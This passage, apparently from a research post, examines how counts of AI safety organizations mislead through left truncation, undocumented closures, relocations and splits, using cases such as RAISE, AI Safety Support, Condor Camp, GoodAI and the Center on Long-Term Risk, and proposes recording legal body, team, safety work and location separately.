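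Active groups outside the hubs are also missing. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, wrote that the technical table left out many Chinese groups, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups, and linked to one in Beijing. The table's only entry at a Chinese university is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University. Another commenter thought dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work were missing. McAleese replied that the ones this commenter named had never come up in the search, and promised to add them.

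The technical table has the same gap for training programmes. It includes MATS and the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workspace that hosts training programmes, but not WhiteBox Research, a Filipino nonprofit that trains researchers in and around Southeast Asia. A search that can miss an active group with an English website will almost certainly miss a closed one that worked in Tagalog.

The post's totals don't all agree, so anyone who uses the data should also count the rows. The text gives 70 technical organizations with 629 full-time staff. The table has 69 rows, whose staff add up to 629, but its last line gives totals of 70 and 645. An earlier version listed Apart Research twice. McAleese agreed to remove the duplicate when a commenter pointed it out, but seems not to have updated every total. For non-technical organizations, the text gives 49 with 500 staff, while the table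 has 45 with 489. These differences have little effect on the survival rate (66 of 69 is still 96 percent) or on the estimate of the field's size, which was the purpose of the analysis.

### How a list made today exaggerates growth

McAleese used the founding and closure dates to count the technical organizations active in each year since 2010, and found that the number grew by about 24 percent a year. Organizations that closed before anyone made the list are missing from the counts for earlier years (a problem called left truncation), so those counts are too low.

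Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region always has 64 AI safety groups. Every year a quarter of them close, and 16 new ones take their place. In 2025 someone lists the active groups, notes when each one started, and uses those start dates to count how many groups existed in earlier years.

| Year | Groups that really existed | Groups that a list made in 2025 shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 27 |
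| 2023 | 64 | 36 |
| 2024 | 64 | 48 |
| 2025 | 64 | 64 |

There was no growth, although the list seems to show growth of 33 percent a year. Of the 64 groups that existed in 2022, 48 were still open after one year, 36 after two, and 27 after three.

The same calculation works for a field that really is growing. Let g be the true yearly growth in the number of groups, and h the share of groups that close each year, whatever their age. A group that was active k years ago is on today's list only if it survived all k years, so the list shows a fraction (1 − h)^k of the groups that were active then. Each year closer to the present, the true number is 1 + g times as large, and the fraction that the list shows is 1/(1 − h) times as large. The growth that appears in the list is therefore:

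(1 + g)/(1 − h) − 1

In the example, g is 0 and h is 0.25, which gives 1/0.75 − 1, or 33 percent.

We can use the closure rates from the previous section to adjust McAleese's estimate of 24 percent annual growth. If AI safety organizations closed as often as the voluntary social service organizations, about a fifth of which were gone after five years, the field grew by about 19 percent a year. If they closed as often as American businesses, it grew by about 9 percent a year. If 19 percent of them closed every year, it did not grow. These figures are rough because they assume that the list includes every active organization and no closed ones, when it actually includes three closed ones.

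Other errors work in the opposite direction, at least for the number of staff. McAleese assumed that each organization had always had as many safety staff as it has now, so Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 in every year since 2010. One commenter remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Inflating the early years makes the number of staff seem to grow more slowly than it did. The figures for the most recent year, 2025, are probably too low. Another commenter noticed that the curves seemed to flatten that year, and McAleese answered that it was only September and the list did not yet have all of the year's new organizations.

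Counts made at the time avoid left truncation because they include groups that have since closed. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 300. The 2025 analysis puts it at about 600, a growth rate of 26 percent a year, but the second search may have been more thorough. *Methodology* had the same difficulty when its review went from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025, and it gives both reasons: "We looked harder and the field has grown."

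A better comparison uses the same count on both dates. In 2022, McAleese found 45 researchers who had tagged their Google Scholar profiles with AI governance, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Some of them may have worked on the subject for years before adding the tag, but it is hard to explain such a large increase without real growth. So the field has grown, but it is unclear how much of the growth in the number of organizations is real.

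This matters for success rates because a single list can fit two very different histories. The number of groups in the invented region might have grown from 27 in 2022 to 64 in 2025 without any group ever closing, so that all 64 attempts survived. Or the 64 groups might be what remains of 112 attempts, of which 48 closed. The names and founding dates on the 2025 list could be the same in both cases. A list saved from 2022 would show which history was true. In the first case it would have 27 groups, all still running in 2025, and in the second it would have 64, of which 37 had closed by 2025.

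## Groups that closed, and why

A list saved in 2022 would show which groups have closed since then, but not why they closed or what they had achieved. Usually only the people involved know that, and few of them have written about it. Four closures of AI safety groups that started outside the main hubs have enough of a public record to discuss: RAISE in the Netherlands, AI Safety Support in Australia, Condor Camp in Brazil, and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City. Only the founders of the first two seem to have explained publicly why their groups closed.

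### A course that lost its funders

RAISE tried to build an online AI safety course, with diplomas, for people who wanted to do research but couldn't find anywhere to learn how. Its founder was a bachelor's student in the Netherlands with 10 to 15 hours a week to spare, no dedicated co-founder and no contacts among funders. In a post-mortem on RAISE, the founder also admits to having had little technical understanding of the subject.

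More than 80 people volunteered to write material for RAISE, but most did not show up consistently, so it gradually switched to paying people. Donations covered about one low full-time salary, and RAISE never had enough money in hand to last more than two months. The founder spent nearly all their time on overhead and had little left for checking what the others were writing.

After about a year, RAISE moved to the EA Hotel, which gives free or subsidised room and board to people doing this kind of work. The hotel is in Blackpool, in the north of England, which is also outside the main hubs. There the team grew to about four full-time staff and soon had a first usable version of the course.

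Then a major AI safety research organization, which the founder does not name, declined to continue its experimental funding of RAISE, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which often supports small, early projects, rejected an application. When the founder asked what version of RAISE they would fund, they answered roughly that they strongly agreed with the aim, but the course wasn't coming together well enough to be worth continuing. Somebody else in the field said that AI safety needed better research more than it needed more researchers. RAISE stopped in June, apparently of 2019, after about two years. By then the founder had run out of money, had come to think the project less important, and was tired.

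Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum later said instead that RAISE shut down because a study of the course had found no significant improvement. The founder mentions no such study and is frank about the project's weaknesses, so the founder's account is probably more reliable, although it could be incomplete.

People who replied on the forum explained why they had doubted RAISE, but didn't discuss the study. One thought that the team lacked research experience and so taught the obvious things instead of the useful ones. Another expected the most valuable work to come from asking questions that nobody had thought of, which is hard to teach. A third pointed out that courses in the necessary mathematics already existed. If inexperience was the problem, a future founder with a more experienced team could try the same thing, but even that team would fail if nobody can teach the important skills.

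The quality of the course is also hard to separate from the shortage of money. The funders thought the course wasn't good enough, perhaps partly because the founder had been too busy raising money to review it. But they refused funding after the move to Blackpool, when the team was larger and had something to show.

In November 2021, RAISE's founder added a comparison with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a new course from Cambridge that seemed to be succeeding. The founder was surprised to conclude that the difference had little to do with money, time or senior staff. The Cambridge organizers used existing readings, while RAISE had tried to write its own material, which was far more work. If that explains the difference, RAISE's closure is evidence against writing a course from scratch, but hardly any evidence against running one from the Netherlands.

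But the two courses differed in other ways. Cambridge is in a main hub, and its course came some years later, when there was more to read and probably more demand. One success and one failure aren't enough to tell which difference mattered. The founder's advice not to rely on volunteers has the same weakness, since AI Safety Bulgaria began with volunteers and has lasted. (The founder does say that it depends on the task.)

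Parts of RAISE's work continued after it closed. The course material stayed online for anyone to reuse. Robert Miles, who had joined as a lecturer, received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to continue making educational material about AI safety, and the compilers of the AISafety.com map now describe his YouTube channel as the most popular on the subject. RAISE probably deserves little credit for that, but the fund was evidently willing to pay one of the people involved in RAISE to teach AI safety.

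### Closing while a funder decides

AI Safety Support helped people enter the field, especially those who didn't know anyone in it. It offered them someone to talk to, free health coaching, a newsletter and a busy Slack workspace. It also provided fiscal sponsorship, receiving and managing grants for projects that had no legal entity of their own. Its founder eventually announced an "indefinite pause", saying that lack of money was only part of the reason and that offers of funding would not help.

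The founder gave more detail in reply to questions. AI Safety Support had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and ran out of money while waiting for a decision. A few weeks before the announcement, the founder had spoken to a donor who could have paid for a whole year. The donor hesitated, mainly because the fund still hadn't decided. The donor assumed the fund had plenty of money and took the delay to mean that its managers had concerns about the project.

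The fund was short of money, but the founder learned this only a few days after announcing the pause. The founder reasoned that the fund would already have rejected an application below its normal standard. If the donor had known about the shortage, AI Safety Support might have received its year of funding.

It might still have closed at the end of that year. The founder was burnt out and did not want to be in charge the next time money ran low, even if the project was fully funded until then. Another commenter thought the closure was entirely due to lack of funding, and observed that people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. The two causes may have been connected, since months of not knowing whether there will be a salary could exhaust anyone. A researcher who read only that comment would have missed the burnout, just as someone who read only the forum's explanation of RAISE would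 have missed the two refusals.

It is also unclear what closed. AI Safety Support Ltd, the Australian charity behind the project, kept supporting other projects, and the Slack workspace did not need to shut down. The founder went on to Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, and a volunteer group called AI Safety Quest took on some of the work of guiding newcomers. AI Safety Support also stayed on the AISafety.com map for its collection of links. Someone counting organizations might reasonably record a closure, a surviving charity, or a group whose work had passed to others.

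The Long-Term Future Fund is also closing, though it has money left. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers explains that they have decided to step back. Few others made grants in AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but many do now. The managers also think their other work is more valuable. Some of the grants this manager was most excited about, such as those to individuals and companies, were legally awkward for the charity that houses the fund.

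The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers plan to give roughly three quarters of it to existing applicants and similar projects, and the rest to a new fund with a different leader. They chose not to hand over the old name because they thought the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, and that the new team should earn its own record. In a table with a column for closing dates, this fund would look the same as RAISE, which the fund had turned down for a grant.

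### Programmes that closed after producing results

Condor Camp brought Brazilian university students together to learn about AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival. It had far more money than RAISE. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, recommended a grant of $652,465 for the programme, according to Good Ventures' *Condor Camp* (2024). It also lists another grant of $301,197, for a total of about $950,000. A Brazilian researcher who mapped AI safety work in Latin America in 2026 believed that Open Philanthropy had given roughly $800,000 to build up the field in the whole region, which is less than the total for Condor Camp alone. Even someone who knows the region well can apparently underestimate how much funding went to a programme that has ended.

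Condor Camp ran three camps in Brazil and some shorter programmes, then sought money for a camp in South Africa. In that application, it reported that 4 percent of its alumni were in AI safety positions, 23 percent had done some AI safety research, and 25 percent were building local communities. Two students had written a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and started a class on it at their university in Rio de Janeiro. A student group in Rio, impactRIO, had also started in July 2023 with Condor Camp's support.

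The organizers reported these figures themselves in a funding application. Their examples of AI safety positions include a research assistant at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, but also a fellow at SPAR, a part-time research programme that many people would count as training. When the organizers followed up their two most recent camps, six and twelve months later, 70 percent of participants replied. Those who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply, and this survivorship bias among alumni would make the camps look more successful than they were.

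The South African camp in November 2024 had 24 participants and cost $61,004, or about $2,500 per participant. A third of them applied for entry-level positions or fellowships. All of these applicants passed the first screening, but only 8 percent, presumably two of the 24 participants, got much further. Six participants started the first AI safety groups at two South African universities. The organizers also asked what was keeping people out of the field. Over the week, fewer participants worried about lacking knowledge, but the number who worried about funding rose from five to ten, perhaps because they had learned how little funding they could expect.

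Condor Camp had wound down by 2026, according to the researcher who mapped the region. Its director, Medina, was still describing work there in comments that seem to date from 2025, so it probably ended that year or the next. There seems to be no public explanation. The researcher thinks that, in general, the field in Latin America is too thin to sustain such programmes and that relying on one or two foreign funders makes it fragile. Either could explain why Condor Camp ended, but so could the organizers deciding to do something else.

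In the invented example used earlier, a group succeeded if it placed at least one researcher in a safety job. Condor Camp probably met that standard before it closed. Whether it was worth $950,000 is harder to judge, because 4 percent of the students from a few camps can only be a handful of people, and some of them might have entered the field anyway. In the latest Brazilian camp, 82 percent of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar outcomes without it. People aren't very good at judging what they would otherwise have done, but most groups haven't asked their participants this question at all.

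The same researcher describes the AI Futures Fellowship as wound down. ITAM, a university in Mexico City, had announced it as an eight-week programme for January and February 2024. Each fellow would work on a project about the risks of advanced AI, with a mentor who received $1,000. Whether its end counts as a closure depends on whether the organizers had meant to run it every year or only once. The fellowship was open to people from all over the world, so a survey of groups in Mexico would miss a former fellow who now does good work in London or Toronto.

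Funding doesn't seem to have determined which groups in the region lasted. The largest AI safety community there is now in Buenos Aires, and it relies heavily on volunteers and produces much of its research in weekend hackathons. A residential camp can't run this way because it has to pay for a venue, flights and meals each time.

### Few recorded closures in Europe and Asia

RAISE appears to be the only closed AI safety group from continental Europe whose founder has published a detailed account. There seem to be no such accounts for India, Japan, Singapore, the Philippines or China. This is too little evidence to conclude that groups there rarely close.

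A lack of recent news about a group also doesn't show that it has closed. WhiteBox Research started in Manila in August 2023 and planned to run two rounds of a five-month fellowship by April 2025. In the first round, 10 of the 13 participants went on from training to guided research. Although the period covered by the plan has ended, there is no evidence that WhiteBox has closed, and the AISafety.com map still included it in March 2026. That doesn't prove it is active, since the map also included AI Safety Support, so its status should be recorded as unknown until somebody asks the group.

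The best recent survey covers Japan. Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, spent about 120 hours in 2026 researching the finances of Japanese AI safety groups and independent researchers. The survey lists no closed groups, which is natural because its purpose was to find out how much money existing ones could use. Koskinen mentions that people in Japan had held AI safety gatherings since 2018, although these became regular only after AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023. Some of the earlier gatherings may have belonged to groups that lapsed.

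The existing Japanese groups have almost no funding to lose. Shiba AI Lab, with about 35 researchers, has a budget close to zero, as do AI Safety Tokyo and the AI Alignment Network, with six board members each. Koskinen estimates that all the Japanese groups together, excluding the government's AI safety institute, pay for the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. People close to Koskinen had submitted 20 to 25 grant applications that year, and only those for small sums to hire venues succeeded.

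A group like this can survive a rejected application that would have closed RAISE, but people leave if they can't get paid. About a dozen of Koskinen's contacts had come to Japan from overseas, done independent safety research for about six months, and left the field when they couldn't get funding. Some had already completed well-regarded training programmes. Koskinen had spoken to roughly a third of the local community and guessed that the real number was two to four times as high, or about 24 to 48 people.

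Koskinen acknowledges that these are rough estimates by someone trying to raise $2.1 million. But even if the true number were only a dozen, a count of closed organizations would miss all of them. If success means keeping researchers in the field, a city with no closures can still have a serious problem.

### Closures in Washington and elsewhere

Groups in the hubs close too, and for similar reasons. The Center for AI Policy, in Washington DC, tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers and eight briefings. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills. The center closed in 2025 because it did not have enough money to continue.

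One of the centre's former employees considered three explanations for the lack of money: the centre wasn't very effective, funders set too high a standard for advocacy, or funders were biased towards research. The former employee first suspected that funders opposed advocacy in general, but came to give more weight to the centre's own mistakes after several people who knew the funders said these were the main problem. The centre had hired too quickly, some staff didn't suit their jobs, and two members of the founding team left early after disagreements about direction.

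Its executive director, by contrast, thought that funders had relied too heavily on one person's loss of interest in the project, and was still confused about their reasons after several conversations with them. When asked whether the work had made a difference, the former employee said they didn't really know. So it is unclear whether the closure was deserved, even though the group was well known, was based in a hub, and had two insiders willing to write about it at length.

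Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to work on AI safety, closed in 2025 for lack of funding. It found people mostly by email and spoke to them in one-to-one calls. Its closing announcement doesn't give its location, so its closure shouldn't be classed as hub or non-hub without further checking.

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose's staff spoke to 311 people. They say in the announcement that 78 percent reported that the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, but according to a footnote, this is 78 percent of the 52 percent who gave feedback. That is about 126 people, or 41 percent of everyone they spoke to. The true share could be higher, since some of those who gave no feedback may also have benefited. People also answered immediately after a call that lasted 37 minutes on average, when it is easy to feel encouraged.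 Arkose asked people again after six months, but its staff were cautious about privacy and didn't describe individual successes.

Arkose had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and received little or no feedback. When a reader asked why funders hadn't been more interested, the reply was a guess that they might worry about poor outreach putting senior people off. Arkose's staff did not make the frantic effort to save the programme that the Minneapolis study would have predicted. They decided against changing it drastically to please funders whose objections they didn't know, and closed it while they still thought the idea was good.

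### What a closure is evidence of

If funders are at all good at picking groups, a group that closes for lack of funding is more likely to have been weak than one that gets a grant. How much more likely depends on how much money the funders had.

Suppose 100 groups apply to a fund, half of them would do good work, and any group the fund rejects has to close. In an ordinary year, the fund rejects 20 of the good groups and 40 of the weak ones. A third of the closed groups were good, so learning that a group closed should lower our estimate of the chance that it was good from 50 percent to 33 percent. In a lean year, the fund can afford only 13 grants, and it rejects 40 of the good groups and 47 of the weak ones. Of the groups that closed that year, 46 percent were good, so closing is very weak evidence against a group.

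AI Safety Support closed in what seems to have been a year of scarce funding, so the donor was wrong to see the fund's delay as a bad sign. RAISE is different because the funders told its founder that the course itself was the problem.

Refusals by several funders are stronger evidence than a single refusal if the funders judge independently. Suppose the 60 groups rejected in the ordinary year all apply to a second, equally accurate fund that makes its own judgments. It rejects 8 of the 20 good groups and 32 of the 40 weak ones, so only a fifth of the groups rejected by both funds were good. If the second fund copies the first instead, it rejects all 60, and a third of the groups rejected by both are still good. The donor who waited for the Long-Term Future Fund was partly copying it. Arkose's long list of refusals would be strong evidence against it if each funder had looked closely and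 reached its own conclusion, but much weaker evidence if most of them had heard the same doubt from the same person. Since funders rarely publish their reasons, an outsider can't tell which happened.

This also means that most explanations come from one side. Founders know how tired they were and how much money they had, but they have an obvious motive to blame the funding. Funders may know of serious problems they are too polite to mention in public. The account of the Center for AI Policy is unusually useful because its author changed their mind after talking to people who knew the funders' side.

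A group can also close because its founder burns out. This can happen even when the project is excellent, perhaps because it is in demand and nobody else can take over. A donor who needs an organization to last ten years should count that as a weakness, but burnout is a poor reason to conclude that AI Safety Support's earlier work helped nobody.

Staying open is also weak evidence of success. Japan's government AI safety institute has about 30 employees and a budget of $56 million, and doesn't appear to be in danger of closing. Koskinen thinks its main activities, such as hosting discussions and writing frameworks, do little to change how AI turns out, though they have helped establish Japan as a neutral party in international talks. Koskinen may be too harsh, having tried and failed to get money from the institute for local groups. Still, anyone judging by survival alone would call the institute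 a success and Condor Camp a failure without looking at what either had done.

The earlier formula for the error in a success rate needs a value for D, the share of closed groups that succeeded. Of the four documented non-hub closures, only Condor Camp is known to have placed anyone in a safety job, which suggests a D of at least 25 percent. But four cases are far too few to estimate D, and these are unlikely to be typical, since Condor Camp received nearly a million dollars and RAISE had about four full-time staff at its peak. A reading group that stopped after six meetings would probably have placed nobody, and if there were many like it, the true D could be close to zero.

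## Groups that changed purpose, split or moved

Some groups stop working on AI safety without closing, while others continue that work under a new name or in another city. A count of surviving names will include groups that dropped their safety work and may leave out groups that moved or reorganized.

### A company that outlived its safety team

Marek Rosa, who runs a video game studio in Prague, founded GoodAI there in January 2014 with $10 million of his own money. The company wanted to develop general AI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, "as fast as possible". *GoodAI One Year Later* (Rosa, 2016) described 30 researchers in four working groups, one of them an AI safety team. That team studied how to reduce threats from the company's own technology and hoped to form an alliance of researchers committed to developing AI safely.

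GoodAI then took up the problem of an AI race, in which competing developers neglect safety to finish first. It held a workshop on the problem at its office in May 2017 and published the results (GoodAI, 2017). A researcher from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk attended. A later workshop in Tokyo had 14 participants. In January 2018 the company launched a prize round that offered $15,000 for ideas on how to keep developers from ignoring safety and how to share the benefits of AI widely (Rosa, 2018, *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*). By July, GoodAI had received 59 submissions, and people from 41 countries had registered.

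This was real safety work, but it was never GoodAI's main business. The round was part of a larger contest on general AI, for which the company had pledged $5 million in prizes, according to its *About* page. The safety prizes came to 0.3 percent of that.

For a few years afterwards, GoodAI's work in this area was mostly on policy. Its *Ethics & Policy* list includes representing the Czech Republic in an OECD network of AI experts in 2020, and contributing to a European Commission report and an international agreement on AI ethics in 2021. The list has only two later entries, one from February 2022 and a manifesto from 2024.

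Meanwhile, GoodAI had changed direction. In *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life*, Kabát (2024) asked Rosa what had happened since a visit to the company in 2019, when its goals already seemed to have become more short-term. Rosa answered that the language model GPT-3 had changed everything and that GoodAI now focused entirely on building on that approach. It was making *AI People*, a game whose characters run on language models. Rosa's current biography mentions games, autonomous agents and swarms of intelligent drones.

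GoodAI's own pages show very little safety work today. Its home page lists four projects: drone swarms, long-term memory for language models, a personal assistant, and agents with personalities. Both senior research scientists on its team page work on the drones, which are meant to search buildings without a pilot or GPS, for example for firefighters. On the project's page, *Prometheus*, GoodAI says it is also open to defence uses and is looking for investors interested in them.

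Ten posts on the GoodAI blog date from March 2025 to August 2026. Five are about drones, three are about the game, and two are essays. One essay discusses how people might earn a living once AI can do their jobs, and the other discusses humans and AIs evolving together. GoodAI's manifesto, *Society for Resilient Civilization* (2024), calls for keeping a few organizations from monopolizing AI, which was also a concern in the 2018 prize round. It offers technological optimism as an antidote to "AI doomism".

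Someone with a broad definition of AI safety could count the essays and the manifesto. There is no sign of a safety team, a safety prize or any technical safety research, although the company may do unpublished work. But its home page promises to develop "safe" general AI. The version of the motto Rosa gave in 2016, when the company had a safety team, didn't include that word.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* nevertheless counts GoodAI as an active technical safety organization with five full-time safety staff. It is hard to see who they would be. McAleese had to estimate staff numbers from public information, and could easily have given the benefit of the doubt to a company with a safety-related motto and a history of safety projects. The analysis also includes the same five people in the field's total for every year since 2014.

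Whether GoodAI succeeded depends on the criterion. It probably contributed to an international policy document in 2021, but its safety work did not last ten years. It would be fairer to judge the safety team than the whole company, which set out to build general AI. But nobody seems to have announced the end of that team, so a researcher could date it only to some time after August 2016.

### A programme that became a foundation

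The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, spent about two years building a programme on advanced AI. It briefed senior officials in the EU and national governments, and says that official EU strategies cited its research. In 2026 its board turned the programme into a separate foundation called Arq. The announcement, *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, says that Arq will continue the work but be financially and operationally independent.

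CFG says the programme left because preparing for general AI had gone from a niche concern to a mainstream one in the European institutions, and because such a fast-moving field needed an institution of its own. If this is right, the programme left because it was doing well, but organizations tend to be polite in farewell notices, so this may not be the whole story.

A researcher could count this in at least three ways. If CFG's programme ended and Arq is a new group, there were two attempts and one survived. If CFG is still an AI safety group, because it still works on AI alongside biotechnology and other subjects, there were two attempts and both survived. If Arq is the old programme with a new name, there was one attempt and it survived. The survival rate is 50 percent by the first method and 100 percent by the other two, although the work is the same in all three.

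Treating Arq as a new group also makes starting one look easier than it is. Arq began with work that CFG had spent two years developing, and with a leader, Max Reddel, who had directed the programme there. If Arq is advising ministers within six months, that would not show that a founder in Warsaw with no staff or ministerial contacts could do the same. An evaluator could also count the same success twice by crediting both organizations for research that EU strategies cited before the split.

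It is less clear how much of the team moved. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* page listed eight people, including Reddel, but the announcement names only Reddel. If the other seven also moved, Arq is plainly the same group. If most of them stayed or left the field, Arq has the same subject and director, but its future work will depend much more on new hires.

### A research group that left Berlin

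The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, especially suffering that conflict between advanced AI systems might cause. It is now a London charity but started elsewhere. According to its *Transparency* page, volunteers ran it without any spending in 2013, and it spent $28,422 in 2014. It was then called the Foundational Research Institute, and it became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity that also worked in Germany.

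EAF always had purposes besides AI safety. It was set up partly to coordinate the effective altruism community in German-speaking countries, and its other projects included Raising for Effective Giving, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* entry. In 2018 it handed off its community building and concentrated on research. So groups can also change purpose towards AI safety. When they do, counting from their founding date overstates how long they have survived as safety groups, because they got through some of their riskiest years doing something else.

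The Center on Long-Term Risk moved its headquarters to London in 2019, after being based in Basel and then Berlin. Its *Our plans for 2020* (2019) explains that London made it easier to attract and keep staff, and to work with other researchers there and in Oxford. Its study of successful research teams had also convinced the group to bring its researchers closer together.

The move was expensive because the group lost its free office space and living costs were much higher in London than in Berlin. It budgeted $994,000 for 2020, or about $134,000 for each of the 7.4 full-time staff it expected to have. Some people opposed the move and thought the group had not considered it carefully. The group admitted it had sometimes explained the decision badly, and spent some time giving its reasons.

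The legal changes took much longer than the move. In December 2019, the *Investment Policy* (2019) of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) listed the foundation in both Basel and London. The research group has been called the Center on Long-Term Risk since March 2020, when it stopped using the EAF brand but kept EAF as the name of its legal entities (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). The Charity Commission's *Governing document* page shows that a separate British charity was registered in July 2021. Operations moved to that charity at the end of 2021, and EAF has been inactive since 2025.

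Someone working from legal records might therefore report that a Swiss group closed in 2025 and that a London group started in 2021. Those dates are correct for the charities, but the researchers had left Berlin in 2019 and had been working together, in one form or another, since 2013. A donor adding up spending on AI safety in Switzerland could also include a good deal of money that paid for work in London, because Open Philanthropy awarded the Swiss foundation $1 million over two years around the time of the move.

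*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the correct founding year for CLR but no location. A reader who looks up CLR's address will count it as a London group and leave its years in Basel and Berlin out of the record of groups outside the hubs.

CLR's history is also evidence that working outside the hubs has disadvantages, since the people running it thought they could hire better in London and were in a good position to know. But the main author of the research agenda they published around the time of the move was a doctoral student in North Carolina who worked for them part-time, so they could evidently get important work from someone who lived in neither city.

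Groups also leave hubs. David Krueger's AI safety research group moved from the University of Cambridge to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* still lists it in Cambridge with 15 full-time staff, the most of any group in the table named after a single researcher. Anyone who corrected the location and then counted groups by where they are now would credit Montreal with a large group that grew in Cambridge. Some of the 15 may not have moved, since doctoral students often stay to finish their degrees.

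### How moving can make non-hub groups look worse

Relocation hides non-hub successes if the groups that leave for a hub are mostly successful ones and people then count them as hub groups.

Suppose founders start 40 groups in the hubs and 40 outside them. Of each 40, 12 succeed and 20 close without succeeding. Six of the successful groups from outside the hubs then move to London.

| How someone counts | Success rate outside the hubs | Success rate in the hubs |
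|---|---|---|
| All groups, by where they started | 12 of 40 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All groups, by where they are now | 6 of 34 (18%) | 18 of 46 (39%) |
| Only surviving groups, by where they are now | 6 of 14 (43%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |

Founders did equally well in both places, but counting groups by present address makes the hubs look more than twice as good. The last row shows what a donor would probably get from a directory. For non-hub groups, the two errors partly cancel, because leaving out the failures raises the success rate and leaving out the groups that moved lowers it. If nine groups had moved instead of six, the donor would have found 3 successes among 11 groups, or 27 percent, which happens to be close to the true rate. For hub groups, both errors raise the rate, so the comparison is misleading even when the non-hub figure is about right.

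The direction of the bias depends on which groups move. Stronger groups are plausibly more likely to move, because moving to London takes money. CLR had 15 months of reserves when it moved, while RAISE, which was always short of money, went to Blackpool instead. But a group might also move because it can't hire where it is. If the groups that left had done worse than those that stayed, counting groups by their present address would make the non-hub record look too good.

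Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety groups have moved in each direction. CLR and Krueger's group are examples of both kinds of move, but two cases are too few to tell which is more common.

If success means placing a researcher in a safety job, and most of those jobs are in the hubs, a group in Manila or Rio de Janeiro will often succeed by sending someone away, as Condor Camp did with the participant who went to Oxford.

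Counting groups by where they started doesn't show what caused their success. A group might struggle in Berlin for six years and do its best work after moving to London. A donor deciding whether to fund a new group in Berlin should count that as a success, since the grant would have led to good work, but a city official who wants to know whether such work can be done in Berlin should not. To answer both, a researcher has to record when the group moved and when it succeeded.

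### Recording four things separately

Much of this confusion comes from asking whether a group "still exists", which combines several questions. It is better to record four things for each group, with a date and a source for each:

- Legal body: whether the organization that ran the group at the start is still active. An official register will often help, though a registered body can be dormant.
- Team: whether at least half of the people who were doing the safety work before the change still work together.
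- Safety work: whether the group, or whoever took over from it, has produced any AI safety work in the past year, such as a paper, a course or a policy briefing. A motto doesn't count.
- Location: the city where the group has its main base now, next to the one where it started.

The thresholds of half the team and one year are arbitrary, and others would do as well, provided that the researcher chooses them before looking at the groups. "Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer. Here is how the four cases come out:

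| Group | Legal body | Team | Safety work | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoodAI's safety team | Active | Unknown | Essays on AI and society; no safety research found | Prague, as before |
| CFG's advanced AI programme | CFG active; work now at Arq | Director moved; others unknown | Continues | Started in Brussels; Arq's base unknown |
| CLR, formerly part of EAF | EAF inactive since 2025; British charity active | Unknown | Continues | Basel, then Berlin; London since 2019 |
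| Krueger's group | Moved from one institution to another | Krueger moved; others unknown | Continues | Cambridge, then Montreal |

A group's team is the hardest thing to establish from public sources, even for groups as well known as these. Emailing someone who worked there would probably settle most cases.

When a group splits, the researcher should link the new organization to the old one and treat them as one attempt. Arq has its own finances, so it can fail in ways that a programme inside CFG could not. Estimates of how often new foundations survive should therefore include it, but it shouldn't go into the same success rate as groups that started from nothing.

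An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Ten AI safety groups start outside the hubs. Five years later, a donor checks on them and, for simplicity, counts each one that has lasted as a success.

Three groups have carried on as before. Two have kept their name and staff but now make other software. One think tank has passed its safety team to a new foundation in the same city and continues to work on other subjects. Two groups have moved to London, where the same people do the same work for a new charity, and their old legal entities have dissolved. The last two have closed, and their members no longer work together.

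| What has to have lasted | Groups that count as successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The team | 8 | 80% |
| The original legal body | 6 | 60% |
| The safety work, anywhere | 6 | 60% |
| The safety work, outside the hubs | 4 | 40% |
| All four: legal body, team, safety work and location | 3 | 30% |

Even with complete information about all ten groups, the donor can get a success rate anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, depending on the counting rule. Two of the rules give 60 percent, but they agree on only four of the six groups they count as successes. Counting legal entities adds the two software makers, while counting safety work adds the two groups in London instead.

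A donor who wants to reduce the risks from AI, wherever the work happens, should probably use the 60 percent figure for safety work. A government that wants experts nearby to advise its ministries should use the 40 percent figure, because the groups in London are not much help to it. The strictest rule suits hardly anyone, because under it a group that moves to a better office in another city counts as a failure.

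## Failures that left no public account

The donor in that example knew what had happened to all ten groups. Someone who looks up real groups will often find nothing about some of them, and has to decide how to count the missing ones. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a review of old grants, though few of those grants went to groups outside the main hubs.

### What one evaluator found out about 23 grants

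In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed the grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something by the time of the review. Sempere worked alone, briefly searched for each grantee on Google and on two forums where people in the field post their work, and judged whether each grant had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable.

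| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
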